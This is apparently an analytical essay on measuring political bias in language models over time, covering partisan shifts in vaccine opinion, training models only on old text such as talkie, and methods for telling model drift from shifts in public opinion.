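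The series on school rules is evidence against sorting as the main cause. If sceptics had only moved between parties, national support would have stayed at its 2019 level of 82%, but it fell to 70% by 2023. Support among Democrats would also have risen as sceptics left, but it stayed at about 85%. Some sorting may still have occurred if other Democrats became sceptical and replaced those who left, but a large part of the change must have come from people changing their minds.

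UC San Diego's *Republicans Became More Vaccine Hesitant as the Coronavirus Pandemic Unfolded* gives direct evidence of this. Ariel Fridman, Ayelet Gneezy and Rachel Gershon surveyed the same 1,018 people every month from March to August 2020. Republicans became less willing to take a future COVID-19 vaccine and more hesitant about other vaccines, such as the flu shot, while Democrats' views stayed the same. The researchers had expected the threat of a new disease to make everyone more favorable to vaccines. They recruited participants through a website for small paid tasks, so the sample did not represent the country, but the changes still occurred within individuals.

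Some of the partisan split over vaccines predates the pandemic. Political scientists David Jones and Monika McDermott found that a modest gap between the parties existed by 2019, according to Good Authority. Their paper *The Evolution and Polarization of Public Opinion on Vaccines* reviewed polls from 2001 to 2021 and found that belief in the usefulness and safety of vaccines, and support for requiring them, had mostly declined. So Americans were already losing confidence in vaccines before the pandemic, which then turned a small gap between the parties into a large one.

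### Leaders, presidents and the pandemic

Political scientists often attribute such splits to cues from leaders. Most people cannot assess vaccine research themselves, so they adopt the positions of politicians and broadcasters they trust. In 2009 the conservative broadcasters Glenn Beck and Rush Limbaugh opposed the Obama administration's campaign to vaccinate people against H1N1 swine flu, and many Republican leaders later encouraged doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines.

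An experiment by the political scientist Matt Motta, described in Good Authority, supports this explanation. Motta asked people whether they would take a hypothetical cancer vaccine, and Republicans were less willing than Democrats. Some Republicans, chosen at random, also read that a Republican member of Congress had championed funding for it. They were more willing than other Republicans, but still less willing than Democrats. A single sentence is a weak cue compared with years of broadcasts, so the experiment probably understates leaders' influence.

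Republican leaders, however, sent mixed messages about vaccines. Trump's first administration paid to speed up the development of the COVID-19 vaccines. At a rally in 2021, Trump endorsed vaccination in front of a hostile crowd but added that people should have their freedoms. His followers seem to have influenced him in that case. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* argues that, because the messages were so mixed, the usual theory that people take cues from party leaders does not fully explain the shift.

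People may also distrust a vaccine because the other party is in government. The political scientist Masha Krupenkin found that Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the smallpox vaccine under George W. Bush, and that Republicans were more sceptical of the H1N1 and MMR vaccines under Barack Obama. Similarly, KFF found that the share of Democrats who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, for reliable vaccine information fell from 88% in September 2023, under Joe Biden, to 55% in January 2026, under Donald Trump. But the agency's advice had also changed. CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides* reports that among people who had heard of new CDC guidance on COVID-19 vaccines, 57% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans said it made them less confident in the administration's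 other vaccine recommendations. Democrats could therefore have been reacting to the president, to the advice or to both.

Control of the White House explains the Republican shift less well. Republicans in Fridman's study became more hesitant about vaccines in 2020, when Trump was president. Their support for school vaccine requirements kept falling after he returned to office, and only 43% trusted the CDC in January 2026.

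Unlike earlier disputes, the pandemic involved a new vaccine that governments and employers pressed on almost every adult. Some objections applied only to that vaccine, such as that it was new and that companies had tested it quickly. Others appealed to freedom and personal choice, and these apply equally well to the MMR vaccine, which American children have received since the 1970s. This may be why doubts spread from COVID-19 vaccines to the MMR vaccine. Motta and colleagues found that the same hesitancy can extend to vaccinating dogs.

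These explanations complement each other. The pandemic made vaccination a daily political subject, and leaders gave their supporters reasons to object that were general enough to apply to older vaccines. Sorting seems to have mattered less than the others, at least until 2023.

### Astrology

Belief in astrology has not changed in a similar way. In autumn 2024, Pew Research Center asked 9,593 American adults whether they believed the position of the stars and planets can affect people's lives, and 27% did. The share was 29% among liberals, 32% among moderates and 20% among conservatives. In 2017, the shares were 32%, 31% and 24%. The slight decline among conservatives was the only statistically significant change in any demographic or political group.

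Liberals and conservatives differ a little more in whether they consult astrology. In 2024, 36% of liberals and 20% of conservatives consulted astrology or a horoscope at least once a year, and 18% of liberals and 7% of conservatives consulted tarot cards. Most did so for fun. Only 13% of liberals and 6% of conservatives used astrology, tarot or fortune tellers mainly because they thought these gave helpful insights.

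Moderates believe in astrology at least as often as liberals do, so it would be misleading to call it a left-wing belief. Sex and income also matter more than ideology. Women are about twice as likely as men to believe in astrology, and people on lower incomes are more than twice as likely as those on upper incomes. Pew found that conservatives were still less likely to believe after it controlled for such differences. Religion accounts for some of the low figures, though not in a simple way, since belief is unusually low among both white evangelicals (19%) and atheists (13%).

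The comparison with vaccines helps to explain why some beliefs change their political associations. States require vaccines for school, but people who reject astrology face no such requirement, and no party campaigns for or against it. In 1988 Americans learned that Nancy Reagan had consulted an astrologer about the schedule of her husband, the Republican president, but the story embarrassed the White House and gave Republicans no reason to take up astrology. Seven years is a short period, however. Gallup polls from 1990 to 2005 put belief in astrology between 23% and 28%, which suggests that the total has been stable for longer, but changes on the left and right could have cancelled out.

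### Alternative medicine, wellness and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

Alternative medicine, which covers treatments outside standard medical practice such as homeopathy and many herbal remedies, has long had supporters on both the left and the right. In the 1970s, members of the far-right John Birch Society campaigned for laetrile, a supposed cancer drug made from a substance in apricot kernels. Around the same time, many people in the left-leaning counterculture turned to herbal medicine. Republican Senator Orrin Hatch and Democratic Senator Tom Harkin both championed the 1994 law that loosened federal control of dietary supplements.

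In 2011, Charlotte Ward and the sociologist David Voas described a mixture of New Age spirituality and conspiracy theory that they had observed mainly on the internet, and named it "conspirituality". Its followers believe that a secret group controls, or is trying to control, politics and society, and that humanity is going through a change of consciousness that will help people resist. Ward and Voas found the mixture surprising because New Age culture tended to be optimistic and mostly female, while conspiracy theory was pessimistic and mostly male.

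Egil Asprem and Asbjørn Dyrendal, who study the history of esoteric religion, replied in 2015 that the mixture was neither new nor surprising. They argued that people who reject official science and religion had long shared books, meetings and ideas, and readily believed that the authorities suppress the truth. If Asprem and Dyrendal are right, the yoga teachers and wellness influencers who denounced vaccines in 2020 had not necessarily moved from left to right. They may have distrusted medical authority all along, with that distrust becoming tied to a party during the pandemic. Both sides argued from texts and history rather than surveys, so their debate doesn't show how many such people there are or how they vote.

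Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is a well-known example of someone who kept a health belief, in his case a suspicion of vaccines, for about twenty years while his political allies shifted from Democrats to Republicans. Kennedy, a nephew of President John F. Kennedy, was an environmental lawyer and a Democrat. In 2005 he published an article claiming that a mercury-based preservative in vaccines had harmed children, which the magazine *Salon* later retracted. He entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination in April 2023, became an independent that October, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. In February 2025 the Senate confirmed him as health secretary with no Democratic votes.

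Kennedy's move came too late to have caused most of the Republican shift. Republican support for school vaccine rules had already fallen from 79% to 57% by March 2023, a month before he began his campaign as a Democrat, and it fell only another 5 points over the next two and a half years. Republican voters probably became more sceptical first, which made the party a better fit for Kennedy.

In office, Kennedy has affected federal vaccine recommendations. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that federal policy has moved towards fewer routine childhood vaccines and more individual choice. KFF's *MAGA and MAHA Parents Are More Likely Than Others To Think* (2026) finds that Kennedy's shorter vaccine schedule does not reflect the views of most parents but may appeal more to Trump's base.

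Kennedy also chairs the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission, whose reports have covered diet, exercise, screen time, highly processed food, prescription drugs and vaccines, according to KFF (2025). In 2010, Americans associated a federal campaign for healthier food with Michelle Obama, and many Republicans resented the new rules for school meals. By 2025, a Republican administration had adopted the cause. The commission's subjects range from well-supported advice about exercise to vaccine doubts that have not held up in scientific testing, so support for the movement is a poor guide to what someone believes. For example, 69% of parents who support it told KFF in 2026 that the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh the risks.

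### The same correct answer in different years

Suppose a chatbot always tells parents that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that schools should require it. The first two statements report evidence, which has not changed. The third is an opinion about policy. In 2016 hardly anyone would have taken any of these statements as a sign of party affiliation, but by 2025 a Republican reader had much more reason to think the chatbot sounded like a Democrat.

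Existing tests would treat the three statements differently. The filter from the replication of the *Washington Post*'s test removes any question on which fewer than 30% of either party favour their own side's answer. In 2019 only 20% of Republicans wanted parents to be able to refuse the MMR vaccine, so the filter would have removed a question about whether schools should require it. That share rose to 42% in 2023 and 47% in 2025, so the filter would now keep the question. A chatbot that argued only for the requirement would then count as one-sided. At most 22% of Republicans thought in 2025 that the vaccine's risks outweighed or equalled its benefits, so the filter would still remove a question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

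In this case the filter happens to separate the policy from the evidence, but a false belief can also become popular enough to pass. In 2021, 27% of Republicans accepted a link between vaccines and autism, 3 points below the threshold. If the share had reached 30%, a chatbot that correctly denied the link and made no case for it would have counted as left-leaning. In November 2026, the share of Republicans who thought that American children get too many vaccines was exactly 30%, according to YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026). Sampling error alone could determine whether a question about that belief qualifies for the test.

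An answer can also become less closely associated with one party. In September 2023, advice to trust the CDC on vaccines would have matched the views of nearly nine in ten Democrats. By January 2026, only 55% of Democrats trusted the agency, 12 points more than Republicans, so the same advice would be a much weaker sign of the speaker's party. It might also have become worse advice, since the agency's recommendations had changed. A chatbot with a 2024 knowledge cutoff that relied on the agency's name would be endorsing a vaccine schedule that was not in its training data. If it cited the studies of the MMR vaccine instead, its answer would not depend on who was running the agency.

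## Where does a model get its sense of the middle, and from what date?

Republican support for school vaccine rules fell from 79% to 52%, and a language model released in 2026 has learned from text written before, during and after that fall. If half of its text on the subject came from before the fall and half from after, and training simply averaged the two, the model would put Republican support at about two-thirds, which was briefly true during the fall but no longer is. A model's sense of which views are ordinary does come from material of many dates, though training doesn't average opinions this neatly. That sense depends on the pretraining text, the examples and ratings used in post-training, and the instructions the model runs under.

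### The mix of periods in pretraining text

If most pretraining texts that mention married women working treat it as unremarkable, the model learns that a continuation treating it as a scandal is improbable. Nobody has to label either view as moderate or extreme. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the result a "centre of gravity" and illustrates it with GPT-3, an early model trained mostly on American text. When given a text that put collective safety above individual entitlement, GPT-3 recast it in terms of the American gun rights debate.

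The periods a model's training text comes from should matter in the same way as the countries. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that various models assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 assigned about the same probability whatever the date of the event, with a slight rise for recent decades that they attribute to a larger share of modern text in its training. However, the descriptions came from Wikipedia, so even the eighteenth-century events were described in modern wording.

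A test of opinions gives more direct evidence. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair showing how people in one country answered the same question in two different years. They named the country and year and asked six models to predict what percentage of people chose each answer. Where opinion had changed noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to the results from the same one of the two years in 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Each prediction was closest to its own year's results in only 9% to 15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 gave similar predictions for both years.

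These models seem to have something closer to a single picture of each country than a separate one for each year. An earlier study that Saha and colleagues cite found that models' answers match contemporary opinion better than older opinion. The six models included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so newer models may do better.

### The examples and ratings in post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then moves to preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated which stage sets a model's stances. They trained small Llama and Qwen models and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive,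 neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect, and it came early. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability was near its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely made it more neutral but raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. The difference came from the datasets, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples on the test's topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

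Neither dataset was meant to teach political views. The chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that its tendency to give neutral answers carried over to the new models. If so, part of a 2025 model's neutrality came from decisions OpenAI made about a chatbot released in 2022.

Preference training on two popular datasets had little effect on the models' stances, because the better and worse answers mostly differed in style. When the researchers trained on pairs of answers that took opposite sides, the effect depended on the training method. One method raised the probability of supporting immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, while another barely changed it. The study covers small open models and leaves out pretraining, so it doesn't show how much each stage of training contributes to a commercial model's stance.

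How closely does a model reproduce the balance of opinion in its examples? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied that balance in steps of 10 percentage points. For one set of experiments they chose 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They scored each trained model by

agreement = D / (D + R),

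where D and R are the numbers of its answers that matched the Democratic and Republican majorities. If 70% of the examples were Democratic and the model simply reproduced the mix, it would score 0.7. On the questions its examples covered, training generally pushed the score further from 0.5 than the mix itself. The lean also spread to questions that the examples did not cover. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mix.

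Training on a balanced set of examples did not always remove an existing lean. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought the models back to about 0.5, but one common form of preference training left them close to where they started. The examples also follow each party's majority answer at the time of a survey, so a set that is balanced when developers build it can become lopsided after a party changes its position.

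The people who rate a model's answers may introduce their own political lean. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models tuned on human feedback align most closely with liberal, well-educated people on high incomes. The raters could have caused this pattern, but the pretraining text could have too.

### The instructions a model runs under

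Developers usually place standing instructions ahead of a user's question, and they can rewrite these in a day without retraining the model. Instructions can have a large effect. In the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 gave far fewer one-sided answers after a critic removed the instructions.

The effect of instructions also depends on the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues tried several interventions on a small Llama model while it was running. One, called "override", flipped an average of 58% of answers in versions that had been neutral after both the first and last stages of training, but 2% in versions that had leaned Republican after both. Instructions may therefore do little to change a stance that post-training has repeatedly reinforced.

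An instruction can also include today's date, but that doesn't supply current public opinion. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, naming the year did little overall to bring the models' predictions closer to the survey results.

### Models trained only on old text

Commercial models learn from text from so many periods that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one period. Several groups have instead trained models only on text from before a chosen date.

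| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | English texts from London, from 1800 onwards |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from library books |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | Up to 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly from periodicals |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
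| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English |

The largest of these models, talkie, learned from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that they used texts only up to the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They trained a filter to recognise phrases from later periods and removed the documents it flagged. They also avoided the newest software for reading scanned pages because it tended to insert modern facts.

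Some later text still got into talkie's training data, and the model can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yet its answers also treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The later text seems to have added scattered facts without updating the model's outlook.

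Post-training is a more serious problem, since ordinary examples would teach talkie how a modern chatbot behaves. Its developers made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to polish them. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. A smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. A modern judge could also have softened talkie's moral opinions, which would be much harder to notice than a listicle.

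TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, allowing its example answers to contain only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the", though Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked. Even so, an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dated to 1789, the year the series began.

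They tested TypewriterLM on facts, reasoning and language, not on politics or morals. They warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and that finding them would require asking the model specific questions and judging its answers. The model's definitions do suggest what was ordinary in its training text. It defined a "wheel" as a disk that a locomotive turns and a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses.

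Models can pick up prejudice from the text in the same way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements like those printed in the period. Kocur had removed documents containing words such as "gestapo", but had no reason to remove prejudice that was really in the sources.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie and GPT-5.5

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. Each model supplied a one-word verdict and then a reason. The twelve situations were:

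- married women's paid work
- contraception
- the death penalty
- physical punishment of children
- euthanasia
- abortion
- marriage between people of different races
- sex before marriage
- same-sex relations
- women in high political office
- police permits for buying guns
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher

The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. talkie called both the death penalty for murder and striking a child who misbehaves "justifiable". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences "are hostile to harmony in marriage".

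The researchers deliberately chose contested questions, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how far morality in general has changed. Four of the questions came from a list of those on which American opinion had moved the most. The models' answers also varied more than the verdicts suggest. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question and based each verdict on the side that a model took most often, but the answers on euthanasia and physical punishment were split. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two options because it had avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 answers in early trials. Without that restriction, a user would often have received no verdict.

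It is also uncertain how well talkie represents public opinion in 1930. There were no national polls on these subjects at the time, so Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest Gallup results, which date from 1936 to 1969. The verdicts matched the majority view in five of eight cases, a result that coin tosses would equal or beat 36% of the time. Public opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls. Surviving print is also not a fair sample of public opinion, because publishers, judges and journalists wrote far more of it than farm labourers did, and libraries kept only some of what was printed.

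The experiment measured how talking to each model affected people's view of the past. The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. The participants chatted with their model and tried to predict its verdicts on four of the situations. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today value being kind, honest, nice and good, and how much people valued these things 100 years ago.

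| Measure | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people today minus rating of people 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share who thought people value morality less today | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

Most participants began with the common belief that morality has declined. After talking to talkie, they rated the past and present about equally. The gap between the two ratings shrank by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Participants rated the past lower than before but didn't change their rating of the present. They showed little sign of reconsidering their own values.

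This was a large effect for a session of about 22 minutes, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, and participants knew which kind of model they had. They often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they presumably expected to disagree with it. The experiment shows that talkie can change people's picture of 1930, but not that the new picture is more accurate.

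Participants generally found GPT-5.5 familiar and close to their own values, although some thought its emphasis on autonomy, equality and preventing harm showed a liberal bias. A model's answers can seem neutral to people who share the assumptions behind them.

### Can a current model speak from an earlier date?

If a current model could accurately adopt the outlook of 1900 or 1960, researchers could locate an earlier middle without training a new model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 866 questions, each with a specified context, based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question asked how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model had to answer as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, whereas a British government report of 1882 had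 credited Macaulay. An answer crediting Macaulay could therefore suit the general period but still be wrong for Basu.

Current models did very well at supplying facts and filling in missing passages, but were weaker at writing something new that suited a context. The best score on those writing tasks was 71.7, from GPT-5.6, on a scale where authentic answers from the period average 90. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, and its prose usually sounded right to within about four years. But the models tended to exaggerate whatever differs most from modern norms. They used "thee" and "thou" where no one would have said them, and made female characters too pious. A current model asked for the view of an ordinary conservative in 1890 might similarly produce someone more extreme than most conservatives of the time.

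The models did use the context. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its score for new writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3. This is compatible with the finding that naming a year hardly improves predictions of survey results. The contexts often included the writer's occupation and the kind of book as well as the date, and imitating one writer is a different task from estimating how a whole population divides.

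talkie scored only 32.9 for new writing, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. But when the researchers measured how probable each model found authentic answers compared with wrong or anachronistic ones, talkie did best of the seven open models they tested. Its sense of what was likely in the period is better than its ability to write a good answer. The benchmark has the same bias towards published writers as talkie's own text, so neither result says much about people who left no writing.

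### How far this applies to a 2026 model

Talkie's disapproval of interracial marriage most likely came from the period writing it was trained on, since nobody wrote a rule telling it to disapprove. A 2026 model's approval probably also comes largely from its training text. This doesn't make the two views equally good. The periodic table is correct even though chemists accept it partly because they studied after 1869.

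A 2026 model's sense of the political middle probably has no single date. Its pretraining text may span centuries, its post-training examples may come from older chatbots, and its instructions may be a week old. These sources will mostly match on questions where opinion has been stable. On vaccine rules they may differ, and the model's default could be several years behind the parties' current positions. The result also may not match public opinion in any year, since developers choose the post-training examples and can train a model to avoid taking sides.

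It is also unclear how much of the contrast between talkie and GPT-5.5 comes from the date of their text, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable and had different post-training. For a closer comparison, Yakura and colleagues suggest using the "modern twin" built by talkie's developers, which has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training, but was trained on recent web pages. If the twin's answers to the twelve questions matched GPT-5.5's, the difference in text would explain most of the disagreement. If they matched talkie's, the explanation would have to be GPT-5.5's size or post-training.

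## How can one tell whether the model moved or politics did?

A political bias score can change because the model gives different answers or because the reference point has moved. Let mₜ be the model's position in year t and rₜ the reference point, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. The measured bias is

bₜ = mₜ − rₜ,

and its change between two years is

b₂ − b₁ = (m₂ − m₁) − (r₂ − r₁).

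The score shows only the combined effect of the model's movement and the public's. Suppose a model stays at −1 while the public's midpoint moves from −1 to +1. The model's score goes from 0 to −2, as it would if the public's midpoint had stayed at −1 and the model had moved to −3.

The midpoint of public opinion does move. Pew Research Center's *Political Polarization in the American Public* uses a scale of ten questions dating from 1994, on subjects such as welfare, immigration, homosexuality and military strength. Each liberal answer counts as −1 and each conservative answer as +1, so scores run from −10 to +10. The average American scored +0.6 in 1994 and −0.6 in 2014. A model that scored 0 in both years would have been slightly left of the public in 1994 and slightly right of it in 2014.

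Pew warns that an average below zero doesn't mean the typical American had become more liberal than conservative. In the same 2014 survey, 36% of people called themselves conservative and 23% liberal. A tester who based the midpoint on how people describe themselves would therefore place it further right than one who based it on their answers.

### When the scoring key goes out of date

An answer can also switch political sides. A model might give five left-coded and five right-coded answers on a ten-question test. Over the next decade, two of the right-coded answers could become left-coded, as opposition to tariffs might. If the model still answers exactly as before, seven of its answers are left-coded and three are right-coded under an updated key. With left-coded answers scored −1 and right-coded answers +1, its total falls from 0 to −4, though it would still be 0 under the old key.

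A fuller formula includes these changes:

bₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ sᵢₜ aᵢₜ − rₜ.

Here aᵢₜ is the model's answer to question i (+1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing) and the only term that comes from the model. The side sᵢₜ is +1 if agreeing is right-coded and −1 if it is left-coded, and wᵢₜ is the weight of the question.

Two questions account for much of the shift on Pew's scale. On homosexuality, both parties became more accepting and the gap between them grew only from 16 points to 21, so the shift was mainly a change in opinion. On immigration, 64% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats saw immigrants as a burden on the country in 1994, compared with 46% and 27% in 2014, according to Pew Research Center. The scale counted that answer as conservative in both years, although it did not predict a person's party in 1994 and predicted it fairly well by 2014.

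Pew used the same ten questions again in 2017, although they leave out later disputes such as those over surveillance and terrorism.

### Have the models moved?

Researchers can isolate a model's own movement by asking the same questions repeatedly and scoring the answers the same way. Two studies of ChatGPT did this with questionnaires. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated version names to identify which model produced each answer. Across 4,000 answers, the newer versions leaned less to the left. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reports more than 3,000 tests and also found a rightward shift, although the newer versions still scored as left-wing and libertarian. Because the questionnaires were fixed, these shifts must come from the models. But a questionnaire's zero point doesn't move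 with public opinion, so the shifts don't show that ChatGPT came closer to the American public.

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 topics every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right, more so on some topics than on others. The shifts often coincided with new model releases. This suggests that the models moved, since there is no reason to expect public opinion to jump on the day a company releases a model.

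The models also hedged more as the weeks passed. If their answers were slightly left of centre at the start, more hedging would have moved the average towards the middle and therefore to the right, without any model adopting a right-wing view. The questions stayed the same, and the general meaning of left and right changes little in 36 weeks. But the questions came from real changes in regulation, and parties sometimes quickly reverse their positions on a policy that a government has just changed. It would be worth checking whether the drift remains when any questions affected by such reversals are removed.

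Random variation can also look like drift. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured this variation by giving five chatbot configurations, three of them versions of Claude, the same prompt twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump in his second term, using a scale of −5 to +5 for each action's long-term effect on the United States.

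Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev listed the actions in a new order each day. Over the following weeks the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Anyone who had asked once at the start of the month and once at the end would have seen a much larger change than that, and most of it would have been noise.

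Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes that users had little way of noticing:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual. On the same days it wrote longer comments and rated the hypothetical reforms in a second prompt as less contested.
- After Mistral moved users to a new interface, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its highest effort setting, 14% of its scores were zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. It then went back to normal, and Vasilyev could not find out why.

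Vasilyev compared each chatbot with its own earlier answers rather than with a public midpoint, so the standard of comparison stayed fixed. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the chatbots were neutral. Their ratings averaged +2.65 for Obama's actions and −2.95 for those of Trump's second term, but nobody knows what averages a neutral judge would give.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) generalises the idea of a same-day baseline. A tester first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The tester then retrains the model to change its behaviour by increasing amounts and notes the smallest change the test detects. Kaplan applied this method to safety rather than politics and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

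An AI judge scored Kaplan's answers. If a judge makes the same errors before and after a change, they cancel out in the comparison. For example, a judge that places every answer five points too far left will still measure the distance between two answers correctly. But it will miss a change that it can't recognise. A judge that never changes will also keep the political vocabulary of its training data, so it is better at measuring how far a model has moved than how far the model is from today's public.

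Another approach is to include questions whose answers should not change. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models 573 questions in 22 wordings almost daily from July to November 2024. Some answers could reasonably change with the campaign, such as which candidate would win a state. Others should have stayed the same, such as what Americans had been debating about healthcare before 2024. A further 32 questions were unrelated to the election, including problems in mathematics and medicine.

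Some models changed abruptly even without internet access, so news about the campaign could not have been the cause. GPT-4o's answers jumped at the start of October because of an update by OpenAI. Several Claude and GPT models also changed on 3 September, for reasons Cen and colleagues could not identify. Many of the changes were trivial, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet beginning to apologise before refusing to predict vote shares. Cen and colleagues measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning, which shows that a model has changed but not whether it moved left or right.

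### Old models and present-day pairs

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored models released over several years on 50 pairs of topics, each with a left-coded and a right-coded member. The pairs include Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, gun control and Second Amendment rights, and the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Each model had to praise and criticise both members of every pair. GPT-5.5 judged how similar the rhetoric was on the two sides and how helpful the answers were. Higher scores are better on both measures.

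| Model, oldest first for each company | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The scores show no steady improvement. Phan and colleagues also average the two measures, and Claude's average rose from 36.5% to 51.8%. But the whole increase came from helpfulness, while Claude's rhetoric became less similar on the two sides. The helpfulness score is averaged over all answers rather than compared between the two sides, so a model that refused everyone equally would score badly without favouring anybody. Claude 3 Opus may have been more cautious than later versions rather than more biased.

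Every model was tested with the same pairs and the same judge, so the differences come from the models. However, the pairs reflect the politics of 2026, so the results show how evenly GPT-4 treats topics that Americans now regard as opposed. Some of those topics may have been less clearly opposed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. As with Anthropic's pairs, the scores would not change if the sides swapped, but a pair would no longer measure political bias if people stopped seeing it as political opposites.

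### Putting two publics on one scale

To find out whether the public moved, a tester has to compare surveys from different years, and the questions may have changed their meaning in between. Item response theory, a set of methods that began in educational testing, offers a way to check. It describes each question by how people at different positions answer it. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, use one common version for language models. Applied to left and right, it is

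Pr(right-coded answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the respondent's position, β is the position at which someone is equally likely to give either answer, and α measures how sharply the question separates left from right. If β is 0 and α is 1, a person at +1 has a 73% chance of giving the right-coded answer and a person at −1 has a 27% chance. If α is 0, both have a 50% chance, so their answers give no information about their politics.

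Each of the four kinds of political change affects these numbers differently. When opinion on a single question shifts but the sides stay the same, β changes. When a question comes to count for more or less, α grows or shrinks. When a question becomes disputed between left and right, α rises from near zero, as it seems to have done for Pew's question about immigrants. When an answer changes sides, α changes sign.

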